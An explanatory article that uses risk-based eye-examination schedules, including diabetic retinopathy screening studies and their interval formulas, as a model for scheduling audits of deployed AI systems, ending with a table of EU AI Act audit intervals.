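# Eye-examination schedules as a model for auditing AI systems that keep changing

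## What is the eye-examination schedule, and why compare AI audits to it?

The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), a professional association of eye physicians, recommends that adults have their eyes examined at intervals that depend on age and risk of disease. A healthy 45-year-old should have an examination every two to four years, while someone of the same age with diabetes should have one every year. The AAO spaces the visits by risk because eye diseases often begin without symptoms, some people are far more likely than others to develop them, and examinations take time and money.

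Artificial intelligence (AI) systems pose a similar timing problem. A company can test a chatbot or a loan-scoring program before releasing it, but faults also appear later, so somebody has to decide when to test it again. One answer is to sort the systems by risk and audit the riskier ones more often, as eye physicians do when they schedule examinations.

### The recommended intervals

The intervals come from a guideline that the American Academy of Ophthalmology first published in October 1988 and has since revised about every five years. The figures in the two tables below are from the 2020 edition, *Comprehensive Adult Medical Eye Evaluation Preferred Practice Pattern*, by Chuck, Dunn and colleagues. The next edition, by Wallace, Flaxel and colleagues, appeared under the same title in *Ophthalmology* in April 2026.

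In a comprehensive eye examination, the physician takes a medical history, measures how sharply the patient sees, checks the pupils, eye movements and side vision, measures the pressure inside the eye, and looks at the retina and optic nerve, ideally through a dilated pupil. For much of the examination, the physician is looking for disease that the patient cannot feel. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and tends to reduce side vision first. Diabetic retinopathy damages the small blood vessels of the retina, and age-related macular degeneration destroys central vision. All three can go unnoticed in their early stages. Chuck and colleagues cite a population study in which 63% of participants with an eye disease did not know they had it.

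For people without diabetes, the interval between eye examinations depends on age and risk factors for glaucoma. These risk factors include African or Hispanic descent, a family history of glaucoma, high eye pressure and a thin cornea.

| Age | No risk factors | Risk factors for glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | every 5 to 10 years | every 2 to 5 years |
| 40 to 54 | every 2 to 4 years | every 1 to 3 years |
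| 55 to 64 | every 1 to 3 years | every 1 to 2 years |
| 65 and over | every 1 to 2 years | every 1 to 2 years |

Diabetes has its own timetable, with a separate rule for the first visit.

| Patient | First examination | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 5 years after onset | yearly |
| Type 2 diabetes | at diagnosis | yearly |
| Either type, with a pregnancy planned | before conception, then early in the first trimester | depends on what the physician finds |

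Each entry in the tables applies to a risk stratum, a group of patients who get the same interval because physicians judge their risk to be similar. The ranges are wide. For a healthy person aged 55 to 64, the longest recommended gap between examinations is three times the shortest. A risk factor for glaucoma shortens the range at every age before 65. From 65 on, the range is one to two years with or without a risk factor, because age alone is enough reason for examinations that often.

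The groups in the schedule differ greatly in risk. Among white American women, Chuck and colleagues put the share with macular degeneration at 0.3% between the ages of 60 and 64 and at 16.4% from age 80. Diabetic retinopathy affects 3.4% of the general population over 40, but between 28.5% and 40.3% of people over 40 who have diabetes. Open-angle glaucoma, the most common form in the United States, affects 1.7% of white Americans over 40 and 3.4% of African Americans. These figures count people who already have a disease, but the interval between examinations depends more directly on how fast new cases arise and how long they go without symptoms, and epidemiologists have methods for working that out.

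The schedule starts at different points for the two types of diabetes because the onset of type 1 is easier to date. Type 1 usually comes on abruptly, so the physician knows roughly when retinal damage could have begun. Type 2 can go undiagnosed for years, and the retina may already be damaged by the time of diagnosis. According to government figures in the guideline, about a quarter of American adults with diabetes don't know they have it. A sensible schedule therefore needs a good estimate of when the risk began, as well as an interval between visits.

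The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) has slightly changed its advice for younger adults. Its February 2015 policy statement said routine examinations before about 40 were "not indicated" for people without symptoms or risk factors, but its 2020 guideline recommends one every 5–10 years. For people under 40 at higher risk of glaucoma, the recommended interval changed from 2–4 years in 2015 to 2–5 years in 2020. The two documents agree for people aged 40 and over, and both recommend a first comprehensive examination at 40 for anyone who has not had one.

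### Three categories of patient

The tables are only the starting point for the individual. After each comprehensive examination, the ophthalmologist places the patient in one of three categories.

Category I is for patients with no risk factors whose examination was normal or showed only a need for glasses or contact lenses. The physician discusses the findings with them and suggests when to come back, using the age intervals as a guide. These patients still need periodic visits because glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration become more common with age.

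Category II covers patients who have risk factors but don't need treatment yet. An examination may have found a suspicious sign, or the patient may have diabetes or a family history of glaucoma. The physician considers early signs, known risk factors and how fast the disease could progress. For example, Chuck and colleagues note that patients of African descent may need more frequent examinations because glaucoma tends to start earlier and advance faster among them.

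Category III covers conditions that require intervention, from a prescription for glasses to laser surgery. The age table hardly matters for someone with an active disease. The American Academy of Ophthalmology allows follow-up intervals from hours to several months, depending on the danger and the response to treatment. For glaucoma, a typical case, the systematic review *Retinal Ganglion Cell Degeneration in Glaucoma* cites a multicentre trial in which assessments twice a year worked well for detecting rapid progression, and recommends shorter intervals if the disease advances despite treatment.

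Some of the factors that decide a patient's category, such as age, ancestry and diabetes, are known before the visit, but raised eye pressure and a thin cornea have to be measured. The first examination therefore checks for existing disease and also provides evidence for setting the next interval. The physician reassesses the interval at every comprehensive visit, so a 50-year-old who came in on a four-year interval can leave with a one-year interval or an appointment for the following week.

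Some events require an examination regardless of the schedule. Someone with new symptoms, a change in vision or an eye injury needs one promptly, and someone diagnosed with type 2 diabetes needs one at once. Women who already have diabetes need extra examinations around pregnancy, because pregnancy can speed up damage to the retina. For example, a woman who develops type 1 diabetes at 30 would normally have her first examination at 35. If she plans a pregnancy at 32, she should have one before she conceives and another early in the first trimester, and her physician then schedules the rest based on the condition of her retina. A woman who develops diabetes only during pregnancy (gestational diabetes) needs no extra examination, since her risk of retinopathy does not appear to rise.

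### Why not examine everyone every year?

The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) has given two main reasons for longer gaps between examinations. The first is that examinations of healthy young people seldom find anything. Serious eye disease is rare in young adults and becomes steadily more common after 40, and Chuck and colleagues cite evidence that examining the retina through a dilated pupil finds little in people without symptoms, especially younger ones. The second reason, which applies only to adults under 40, is that a routine yearly examination "unnecessarily escalates the cost of eye care". For older adults, the 2015 statement bases the frequency of examinations on age, the patient's specific condition and the likelihood of finding an abnormality.

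For people under 65 with no symptoms or signs, the guideline acknowledges that there is "little evidence in the literature to define the optimal frequency" of examinations. For older people, it cites a study that followed a nationally representative group of patients aged 65 and over on Medicare, the American public health insurance for that age group, for five years. Those who had their eyes examined more regularly lost less vision and less of their ability to manage daily life, and each additional year with an examination was associated with a higher chance of still being able to read newsprint. Because the study was observational, other differences could account for part of this result. People who keep their appointments may also be richer, healthier or more careful about their health in other ways. The study is better evidence for regular visits in old age than for any exact interval.

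Optometrists, the other large eye-care profession in the United States, recommend more frequent visits. They examine eyes, prescribe lenses and treat a range of eye conditions, but they are not medical doctors. The first edition of the American Optometric Association's guideline, *Comprehensive Adult Eye and Vision Examination* (2015), recommended an examination at least every two years for low-risk adults aged 18 to 64, and every year from 65. The second edition, in March 2023, recommended a yearly examination for all adults. The association's *Updated Clinical Guideline Reinforces Importance of Annual Eye Exams, Comprehensive Eye Care* (2023) justified the change on the grounds that some diseases develop without obvious symptoms. It added that an eye examination can uncover more than 270 systemic and chronic diseases, from glaucoma and macular degeneration to diabetes and high blood pressure.

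The recommendation became stronger without stronger evidence behind it. Carl Urbanski, who chaired the committee behind the new edition, told the American Optometric Association that it had found no specific evidence for examining every adult yearly. "There remains a gap in the evidence," Urbanski said, and described the yearly visit as the more proactive approach. In 2015, the recommended two-year interval for people aged 40 to 64 had a grade of B, on a scale from A (the best) to D. The yearly interval that replaced it rests on the committee's consensus, according to Guideline Central's *Comprehensive Adult Eye and Vision Examination* (2023), a copy of the association's statements. For people aged 65 and over, the interval stayed at a year, but the grade fell from B to C.

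A healthy person on the AAO's schedule would have roughly 7 to 17 examinations between their 40th and 65th birthdays, depending on which end of each range the physician chose. The same person would have 25 on the optometrists' schedule. More visits catch some diseases sooner, but they cost more, and the optometrists' 2015 guideline lists anxiety, misdiagnosis and unnecessary referral or treatment among the possible harms. Both associations represent people who earn their living from eye examinations, so self-interest does not obviously explain why one of them recommends more.

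Anyone applying the eye-examination schedule to AI audits should therefore be careful about which parts they use. Data on who gets which disease strongly support ranking patients by risk. The intervals between examinations depend a good deal on expert judgement, and for healthy adults under 65, two professional bodies with access to the same research can recommend intervals that differ by a factor of four or more.

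### What is an AI audit?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the program produces useful output. People rarely use a model by itself. A deployed AI system is a model in use, together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and serving software. For example, if a bank's website has an assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages, a language model writes the answers, and the bank and its suppliers add written instructions, connections to other software, filters and the programs that keep the assistant running.

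An update is any change that the provider, the company running the system, makes to any of those parts.

| Part of the system | What it does in the bank's assistant | Example of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Model | writes the answers | the supplier installs new weights |
| Instructions (the "system prompt") | tell the model how to behave in every conversation | the bank adds a line forbidding tax advice |
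| Tools | let the model look things up or take actions | the assistant gains access to customers' accounts |
| Safeguards | block dangerous requests and unsuitable answers | an engineer loosens a filter that blocked too much |
| Serving software | runs the model and delivers its answers | a new setting limits the length of answers |

The size of an update is a poor guide to its consequences. Adding one sentence to the assistant's instructions can alter thousands of conversations a day. Giving the assistant access to accounts doesn't change its weights, but a mistake that used to produce a wrong answer could now expose a customer's finances. Customers may not notice such updates, because the name and web page stay the same.

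A system can also get worse when its provider hasn't changed it. If mortgage law changes, an assistant that gave correct answers in spring may give wrong ones in autumn. Engineers call this drift, a gradual change in performance caused by new inputs or surroundings.

An audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, that ends in a finding. Unlike casual testing, it uses stated criteria. An auditor of the mortgage assistant might start from the requirements that it answer equally well in English and Spanish, never reveal one customer's details to another, and pass complaints on to a human. The auditor would then ask it several hundred prepared questions, try to trick it into breaking the rules, read a sample of real conversations, and record which requirements it met.

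An auditor examining the organisation asks who at the bank approves changes to the instructions, whether anyone tests a new model before customers see it, and what happened after the last complaint. The assistant can be faulty even if the bank's procedures are sound, or do well in tests even if nobody at the bank is in charge of it. Auditors may work for the provider or come from outside, and they may have full access to the system or only the access an ordinary customer has. These differences affect how much a finding is worth, just as an eye examination is worth less without pupil dilation.

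Under the definition above, each deployed system corresponds to a separate patient, even though many systems share the same model. A bank's assistant, a hospital's note-taking program and a homework helper can all run on one developer's model, each with its own instructions and tools. A fault in the model may show up in all three, while a badly written instruction affects only the system that uses it.

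### The proposal

In its simplest form, the proposal has the same parts as the AAO's schedule. Someone, perhaps a regulator or the provider, sorts deployed AI systems into groups by risk, and each group gets an audit interval. As a hypothetical example, a system that helps decide who receives disability benefits might face an audit every year, and one that suggests music every five years. After each audit, the auditor can shorten or lengthen the interval, as the ophthalmologist does after an examination. A serious incident brings the next audit forward, as sudden vision loss does for an eye examination.

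AI audits would need a broader definition of risk than the eye tables use. Ophthalmologists mostly compare how likely different people are to get the same few diseases, and the worst outcome is blindness. AI systems differ as much in the damage a fault would do as in how likely a fault is. A music recommender that fails often may bother nobody, whereas a benefits system that fails once in a thousand cases can leave people without money for rent. The risk groups would have to combine the likelihood of a fault with its severity, and nobody has anything like the AAO's prevalence figures for every kind of AI fault.

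Still, the idea has advantages. It directs skilled auditors to the systems where a fault would do the most harm, and nobody has to watch every system all the time. Providers can budget for a known date, and outsiders can easily check whether a yearly audit took place.

The difficulty is that an AI system can change abruptly between audits. Eyes age, but they aren't replaced, and the diseases that the AAO's schedule is meant to catch mostly develop over months or years. The mortgage assistant can pass its audit on Monday and be running on a different model by Thursday. Eye physicians handle abrupt changes in risk, such as pregnancy in a woman with diabetes, by adding an examination. They can do so because such changes are infrequent and the patient usually knows about them. A provider may change its AI system many times a year without telling the auditor.

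## How is an examination interval matched to risk, and does it work?

Epidemiologists can calculate an examination interval from the rate at which a disease arises and the risk that patients and doctors will accept between visits. They have done this most thoroughly for diabetic retinopathy. Iceland, England and Scotland run national programmes that check the retinas of people with diabetes, and the results show how quickly the disease develops in different kinds of patient.

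### The calculation

The hazard, *h*, is the rate at which patients who don't yet have the disease develop it. If *h* is 0.04 a year, about 4 in every 100 of these patients develop the disease within a year.

The simplest assumption is that *h* never changes. The healthy share of the group then shrinks by the same proportion every month, and after *t* years it equals exp(−*ht*). The rest have developed the disease. The interval risk, which is the probability that a patient develops the disease between one visit and the next, is therefore:

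interval risk = 1 − exp(−*ht*)

Suppose a health service wants to keep this risk at or below some ceiling, *r*. Setting the interval risk equal to *r* and solving for *t* gives the longest acceptable interval, where ln is the natural logarithm:

*t* = −ln(1 − *r*) / *h*

For small risks, −ln(1 − *r*) is nearly equal to *r*, so a planner can divide the acceptable risk by the yearly risk to get the interval in years. If patients develop the disease at 4% a year and the acceptable risk is 2%, they need an examination about every six months, and doubling the yearly risk would halve that interval.

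A longer interval between examinations delays the discovery of disease. If visits are *t* years apart, someone who falls ill between two visits is about equally likely to do so at any point, so the disease goes undetected for about *t*/2 years on average. Each patient needs 1/*t* examinations per year. Doubling the interval therefore halves the number of examinations and doubles the average delay.

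*Optimal Screening Schedules For Disease Progression, With Application to Diabetic Retinopathy* (Bebu and Lachin, 2016) compared yearly visits with visits every two years for people with type 1 diabetes. Over 20 years, the longer interval cut the expected number of visits from 18.4 to 9.8. The expected time that serious disease went undetected rose from 0.15 to 0.30 years, averaged over all patients, including those who never developed it.

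Somebody has to set the maximum acceptable chance of undetected disease, such as 1% or 5%, because the formula does not determine it. That choice changes the interval as much as the medical data do.

### A worked example from Scotland

Scotland's national programme invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over to have their retinas photographed. In *Use of personalised risk-based screening schedules to optimise workload and sojourn time*, Ochs, McGurnaghan and colleagues (2019) analysed the programme's results from 2007 to 2016, covering 19,070 people with type 1 diabetes and 220,276 with type 2. They estimated how often patients developed referable retinopathy, meaning damage serious enough to need a specialist's care. Photographs show only that the disease began between two visits, so their statistical model allowed for the unknown date of onset.

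The Scottish programme grouped patients by the state of their retinas and examined those with no or mild retinopathy every year and those with moderate retinopathy every six months. Under this schedule, an average of 2.4% of people with type 1 diabetes developed referable disease in a year, but the risk differed greatly between the groups. The table shows what happens if every group has the same 2.4% ceiling on risk.

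| Retinopathy at last examination (type 1 diabetes) | Risk in one year | Hazard per year | Interval from the formula | Interval in Ochs and colleagues | Scottish schedule at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.0060 | 48 months | 47 months | 12 months |
| Mild | 3.6% | 0.0367 | 8 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Moderate | 13.2% | 0.1416 | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |

For mild retinopathy, the hazard is −ln(1 − 0.036), or 0.0367 a year. The risk ceiling corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.024), or 0.0243. Dividing 0.0243 by 0.0367 gives 0.66 years, or 8 months. The one-month difference in the top row probably comes from rounding in the published yearly risk.

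Equalising the risk barely reduces the number of examinations, but it shifts many of them to people with moderate retinopathy. Ochs and colleagues calculated that examinations for type 1 diabetes would fall by 1.2%, from 19,963 to 19,724 a year, and that average undetected time would fall only from 5.9 to 5.8 months. The roughly 900 people with moderate retinopathy, about 5% of the total, would receive 27% of all examinations instead of 9%.

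Detection delays would change in the same way. By the half-interval rule, referable disease would go unnoticed for an average of one month, down from three, in patients who had moderate retinopathy at the last visit, and for about two years, up from six months, in patients who had no retinopathy. A schedule can give every patient the same chance of having undetected disease and still leave some with it for far longer.

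The choice of risk ceiling matters more. People with type 2 diabetes had an average yearly risk of 0.6%. If the programme accepted a 2.4% risk for them as well, it could cut their examinations by 73%, but those with no retinopathy would wait 140 months, or nearly 12 years, between visits. Ochs and colleagues doubted that patients or clinicians would accept intervals longer than three years or shorter than three months. One of their compromises sets intervals of 12, 9 and 3 months for the three groups in type 1 diabetes, and 24, 9 and 3 months in type 2. This would cut the total workload by 26% and add 2.3 months to the average undetected time.

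A model that assumes a constant hazard may also be unreliable for setting the longest intervals. Ochs and colleagues considered such a model adequate for short intervals, and letting the hazard change over time did not improve its predictions. But an older study in Liverpool suggests that the assumption fails over longer periods. *Screening Intervals for Diabetic Retinopathy and Implications for Care* (Scanlon, 2017) reports that among the study's patients with type 2 diabetes and no retinopathy, 0.3% developed sight-threatening disease in the first year and 1.8% in the fifth. At the first year's rate, 1.5% would have developed it within five years, but 3.9% did.

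The rise makes sense because a healthy retina has to pass through the milder stages first. Few patients' retinas do so within a year, but more do within five.

#### Does a personal interval work better?

Patients in the same stratum can still differ in age, blood glucose and other factors, so Ochs and colleagues expected to do better by calculating an interval for each person. They supplemented each patient's last two retinal grades with age, sex, years with diabetes, cholesterol and glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood measure of average glucose over the preceding months.

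The extra data improved the predictions only a little. Accuracy is usually measured by the C-statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. In type 1 diabetes, the score rose from 0.757 with the retinal grades alone to 0.771 with everything included.

The personal intervals varied widely. For people with type 1 diabetes and no retinopathy, the median was 61 months, and the middle half ran from 40 to 87 months. Yet the programme as a whole would have needed 2.3% more examinations than the existing schedule, and average undetected time would have risen to 6.8 months. Giving everyone in a stratum the same interval would have led to slightly fewer examinations and slightly less undetected time than personal intervals. In type 2 diabetes, personal intervals shortened undetected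 time by 15% but required 15% more examinations.

Ochs and colleagues thought the retinal grade probably already captured most of what the other risk factors could add. Years of high blood glucose damage the retina, and the damage is visible in the photograph. The result supports sorting patients into a few well-chosen groups rather than making an elaborate calculation for each one, at least where the examination is so informative about what will happen next.

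### An American schedule for type 1 diabetes

The same method produced a more ambitious schedule in the United States. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) enrolled 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes between 1983 and 1989, and a follow-up study, EDIC, kept observing them. Researchers photographed their retinas at intervals of six months to four years. *Frequency of Evidence-Based Screening for Retinopathy in Type 1 Diabetes* (Nathan, Bebu and colleagues, 2017) used about 30 years of these photographs to work out when the next examination should take place.

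The researchers used a Markov model, which treats a disease as a set of stages and estimates how fast patients move between them, whether improving or getting worse. In the final stage, the patient needs prompt treatment, either because fragile new blood vessels have grown on the retina or because its centre has swollen. The researchers aimed to keep the risk of reaching this stage between visits at about 5%.

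| Retinopathy now | Interval for about 5% risk | Proposed interval | Risk at the proposed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years 3 months | 4 years | 2.9% |
| Mild | 3 years 7 months | 3 years | 3.7% |
| Moderate | 4 months | 6 months | 6.6% |
| Severe | 1 month | 3 months | 14.4% |

The calculated intervals come from Bebu and Lachin, who developed the method, and the final column comes from the American College of Physicians' summary, *Study suggests less frequent retinopathy screening in low-risk patients* (2017). The proposed schedule brings healthy patients in sooner than the calculation requires and lets severely affected patients wait longer, so it does not keep everyone's risk near 5%. According to medwireNews' *DCCT data refine retinopathy screening intervals* (2017), only monthly visits would bring the risk in severe disease down to 5.7%. The researchers called their version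 a "practical schedule", and its intervals are easier to remember, but the patients in most danger face about five times as much risk between examinations as those in least danger.

Blood glucose made a large difference to risk. Among patients with no retinopathy, Nathan and colleagues found a 1.0% risk of reaching the final stage over five years if HbA1c was 6%, and a 4.3% risk over only three years if it was 10%. They therefore proposed adjusting examination intervals for HbA1c. Personal data added little to the Scottish model because it started from each patient's last two retinal grades, whereas the American model used only the current grade, so blood glucose could add more to its predictions.

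Over 20 years, the proposed schedule would require an average of 7.7 examinations per patient, 58% fewer than the 18.4 under yearly screening. Bebu and Lachin also calculated that average undetected time among patients who reached the final stage would fall from 0.61 to 0.42 years. Two changes together produced both improvements. Lengthening the intervals for patients with little or no retinopathy, while keeping everyone else on yearly visits, cut the average to 6.7 examinations but raised undetected time to 0.68 years. Seeing moderate and severe cases more often added about one examination per patient and lowered undetected time to 0.42 years.

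That gain depends on the mix of patients. The calculation weights all four stages equally, but about 95% of the Scottish patients with type 1 diabetes had no retinopathy or a mild form. In such a population, more of the new cases would arise during the three- and four-year gaps between examinations, and the average undetected time could rise instead of falling. The drop in the number of visits is the more reliable result.

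Bebu and Lachin also considered minimizing the total cost, counting both the examinations and the harm from late detection. With a constant hazard *h* and an interval *t*, if a visit costs *a* and a year of undetected disease costs *b*, the yearly cost per patient is roughly *a*/*t* + *bht*/2, which is lowest when *t* = √(2*a*/*bh*). Under this rule, quadrupling the hazard halves the interval, whereas the equal-risk rule would cut it to a quarter.

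The cost-based schedule therefore differs less between groups. When Bebu and Lachin assumed that a year of undetected disease cost ten times as much as a visit, the best intervals ran from five years for a healthy retina to one year for severe retinopathy. Under the 5% ceiling, they ran from more than five years to one month. Nobody had measured the cost of late detection, so the factor of ten was only an illustration. A risk ceiling doesn't require an estimate of that cost, which is one reason to prefer it.

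The researchers used the histories of 1,375 people to predict what would happen if patients followed the proposed schedule, but no patient in the study followed it. David Nathan, who chaired the study, told the US National Institutes of Health that further research was needed to show whether the schedule suits type 2 diabetes, which is far more common. In an editorial published with the study, two ophthalmologists worried that varying intervals would be harder for doctors and patients to manage than a yearly visit, and that people on long intervals might stop coming.

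### A randomised trial in Liverpool

*Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Broadbent, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a Liverpool experiment that tested how people behave on such a schedule. The team randomly assigned 4,534 people with diabetes to yearly screening or to an interval based on their own risk. None of them had retinopathy serious enough for referral at the start.

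For each person in the risk-based arm, a computer model estimated the chance of a positive screening result from retinal history, age, years with diabetes, HbA1c, blood pressure and cholesterol. The model then compared this chance with a 2.5% ceiling, which the researchers had agreed with a group of patients and members of the public. High-risk participants returned after 6 months, medium-risk participants after 12 and low-risk participants after 24. The low-risk group included 1,856 of the 2,265 people in that arm. The model recalculated each person's risk at every visit.

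| Result | Risk-based intervals | Yearly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Attended first follow-up | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Sight-threatening retinopathy found within two years | 1.4% (28 people) | 1.7% (35 people) |
| Screening appointments attended | 2,008 | 3,536 |

Broadbent and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would still attend. They had decided beforehand to treat the arms as equivalent if attendance differed by no more than 5 percentage points. Attendance was 1 point lower on the risk-based schedule, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.2 points higher, which met that criterion. The schedule also met the criterion for detecting disease, which allowed a shortfall of up to 1.5 points. Participants on it attended 43.2% fewer appointments, and the cost of the screening programme fell by about a fifth.

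At their first follow-up, 72.3% of high-risk patients attended, compared with 77.3% of similar patients on yearly screening. But because the high-risk patients were invited twice a year, 89.1% of them came at least once within 12 months. A shorter interval can therefore make up for some missed appointments, provided that the same people don't miss all of them.

Broadbent and colleagues considered the clinical data more useful than Ochs and colleagues did. They estimated that a simpler method, based on retinal results alone, would have put 66.9% of participants on the two-year interval, compared with 81.9% in the trial. The two findings are compatible because better prediction can identify more people in Liverpool who can safely skip a year, even if it may not reduce the workload much under a fixed risk ceiling in Scotland.

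The trial is strong evidence that a two-year interval is workable for low-risk patients in a well-run programme, but weaker evidence about the effect on eyesight. Each participant was in the trial for about two years, so people on the two-year interval completed only one cycle. Across both arms, only 63 people had sight-threatening retinopathy, and two of them needed treatment for it within six months of a positive screen. Liverpool had also been screening for more than 30 years, so relatively little disease remained undiscovered. Only 4% of participants had type 1 diabetes. Nearly a fifth of the people invited to join declined because they wanted to stay on yearly screening or did not want their interval to change.

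### Longer intervals in practice

Several countries had tried longer intervals before the Liverpool trial. Scanlon describes 296 people in Iceland with diabetes but no retinopathy who were examined every two years. Anyone found to have retinopathy moved to yearly visits. Over ten years, ten people developed either macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) that needed attention or new blood vessels. All ten had already moved to yearly visits because an earlier examination had found mild disease. The two-year interval was safe for this small group because a warning stage came first and lasted long enough for an examination to detect it.

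Swedish researchers scheduled 1,691 people with type 2 diabetes and no retinopathy for a second examination after three years. Of the 1,322 who were available for it, none had developed severe retinopathy, and one eye needed laser treatment for macular oedema. These results are reassuring about the people who returned, but they leave out more than a fifth of the original group.

In a much larger study, the programmes of the four UK nations pooled the records of 354,549 patients. Among people with no retinopathy at two successive examinations, between 0.3% and 1.3% progressed to referable disease within two years, depending on the programme. Fewer than 0.3% had disease that needed treatment. In 2016, the UK National Screening Committee recommended moving low-risk patients from one-year to two-year intervals. A systematic review published the same year found too little evidence to support the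 change, but its search for studies ended in October 2013.

Dutch guidelines lengthen the interval between eye examinations after good results and shorten it when results get worse. *A personalised screening strategy for diabetic retinopathy* describes a first interval of two years for people with no retinopathy, followed by three years if the next examination is also clear. People with mild retinopathy are examined every year.

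Researchers and committees have proposed intervals of two to five years for people with no retinopathy. The five-year figure comes from an English cost-effectiveness study by Scanlon and colleagues. The proposals differ partly because the populations differ and partly because each group of researchers or committee members was willing to accept a different level of risk or expense. In a simulation of American veterans, lengthening the interval from one year to two caused no additional loss of vision, but losses rose when the interval extended into a third year, which suggests some caution about the longer intervals.

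#### How many patients keep to the schedule?

All these calculations assume that people attend when they are due, and many don't. *Social Determinants of Health and Impact on Screening, Prevalence, and Management*, a review of diabetic eye disease in adults, reports that 11% to 71% of people with diabetes complete the recommended eye screening, depending on the study. Attendance is higher in England, where a national programme invites each patient. Of the 2.59 million people invited in 2015–16, 82.8% attended.

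Patients with good insurance still miss eye examinations. Sloan, Yashkin and Chen, in *Gaps in Receipt of Regular Eye Exams among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 2,151 older Americans with diabetes, glaucoma or macular degeneration over five years, divided into four 15-month periods. Only a third of the patients saw an eye-care provider in every period, and almost a quarter had just one examination in the five years, according to the Florida Society of Ophthalmology's *Eye exam rate among elderly diabetics far below recommended levels*. Attendance was particularly low among people with diabetes whose eyes were still healthy.

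Missed visits lengthen the real interval between examinations. If patients randomly skipped 17% of yearly appointments, the average gap would be about 14 and a half months. In practice, some people attend every time, while others almost never do and have much longer gaps. Someone who misses one visit and waits for the next goes two years without an examination on a yearly schedule, and eight years on a four-year schedule. A programme with long intervals therefore needs a reliable way to follow up with people who miss appointments.

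### Evidence for regular examinations after 65

The evidence is thinner outside diabetes. The American Academy of Ophthalmology bases its interval for people aged 65 and over on the observational Medicare study, in which Duke University economist Frank Sloan and colleagues followed 14,215 people between 1994 and 1999.

Healthier habits among people who keep their appointments could make examinations look more useful than they are, but the opposite bias is also possible. Sloan pointed out in Ophthalmology Times' *Regular eye exams in elderly help functional vision* that people who have trouble reading or driving are more likely to see a doctor. This would make examinations look useless or even harmful, because people with failing sight would have more of them. The researchers tried to remove such biases with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether people get examined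 but don't otherwise affect their eyes. The data cannot fully prove that the chosen factors meet this second condition, and the method works only if they do.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Each additional year with an examination lowered the estimated probability of becoming unable to read newsprint by 12 percentage points, but only about 15% of the sample developed that difficulty during the five-year study. Taken literally, one more year with an examination would have prevented most of the problem, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The records also didn't include what happened after the examinations, such as cataract surgery or glaucoma treatment, so we can't tell from them how the visits helped.

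Other research has found smaller benefits or none. *Early Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Newly Diagnosed Type 2 Diabetes* followed 41,522 people in a national insurance database. Regular screening in the first five years detected more retinopathy among middle-aged and older patients, but it had no significant effect on patients' likelihood of being treated for retinopathy during those years. This study was also observational, and fewer than a tenth of its patients were screened regularly. According to University of Michigan Health's *Vision Screening and Eye Exams for Adults*, the US Preventive Services Task Force wants more evidence on whether even routine tests of how sharply older adults see do more good than harm.

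### What the method assumes

The case for matching examination intervals to risk is therefore strongest for low-risk people with diabetes and intervals of up to about two years. The case depends on eight conditions. They largely hold for diabetic retinopathy but need to be checked again for anything else, including an AI system.

1. **The hazard is steady.** The formula applies one rate to the whole interval. If the rate rises, the formula underestimates the risk, and the error grows with the length of the interval. A sudden jump just after a visit would do the most damage, because the patient would face the higher risk until the next one.

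2. **The disease progresses slowly through a detectable early stage.** In the DCCT/EDIC data, patients spent an average of 4.1 years with mild retinopathy before moving to another stage. A visit every three years has a good chance of catching that. Severe retinopathy lasted an average of only 0.39 years, or less than five months, so a yearly visit would often miss it altogether.

3. **A patient's stratum stays valid until the next visit.** Physicians choose the interval from what they know on the day. In the Liverpool trial, 59% of the medium-risk patients moved to a different interval at least once, but only 8.4% of the low-risk patients did. The group with the longest wait was thus also the most stable.

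4. **There are data on many similar cases.** Ochs and colleagues had about 1.5 million examinations from one country, using one grading system. Even so, they warned that their intervals would suit only countries with similar rates of retinal disease and similar patients. Without such records, nobody can estimate the hazard well enough to put it into the formula.

5. **The test is reliable.** An examination that misses existing disease leaves it undetected for another full interval. If each test independently catches 80% of cases, average undetected time rises from half an interval to three-quarters of one. False alarms have a cost as well. Most Scottish patients whom the photographs flagged for possible swelling at the centre of the retina turned out not to have it.

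6. **Patients develop the disease independently of one another.** One person's retinopathy doesn't give it to the next person in the waiting room. If 10,000 patients each have a 2.4% interval risk, a clinic can expect about 240 new cases, spread over the interval. It doesn't have to prepare for a 2.4% chance that all 10,000 will fall ill on the same day.

7. **The patient does not act on the date.** Someone who knows about an appointment months ahead can eat more carefully in the final week, but the damaged blood vessels will still show up in the photograph. The result on the day therefore represents the patient's condition during the rest of the year.

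8. **Early treatment helps.** Finding a disease sooner is useful only if somebody can do something about it. For advanced retinopathy, physicians can use lasers or injections into the eye to preserve sight. If a new treatment worked at an earlier stage, Ochs and colleagues noted, the programme would have to look for that stage instead and recalculate all its intervals.

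## How often are deployed AI systems audited today?

Most deployed AI systems have no scheduled audits. Where a law or company policy sets an interval, it ranges from three months to five years, and none of these intervals appears to come from a calculation like the one used to schedule eye exams for diabetic retinopathy.

The main rules come from two governments and a few companies. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI systems by risk. A separate EU code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also written rules for assessing their own models.

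| Rule | Subject | What decides the risk group | Interval | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, regulated products | AI in machinery, toys, medical devices and similar goods | the product's class under existing safety law | certificate lasts up to 5 years | usually an outside body |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | systems that identify people by face, voice or other features | area of use | certificate lasts up to 4 years, with periodic audits at no stated interval | an outside body, or the provider if it fully applies official standards |
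| EU AI Act, other listed uses | systems for hiring, education, public benefits and so on | area of use | none | the provider |
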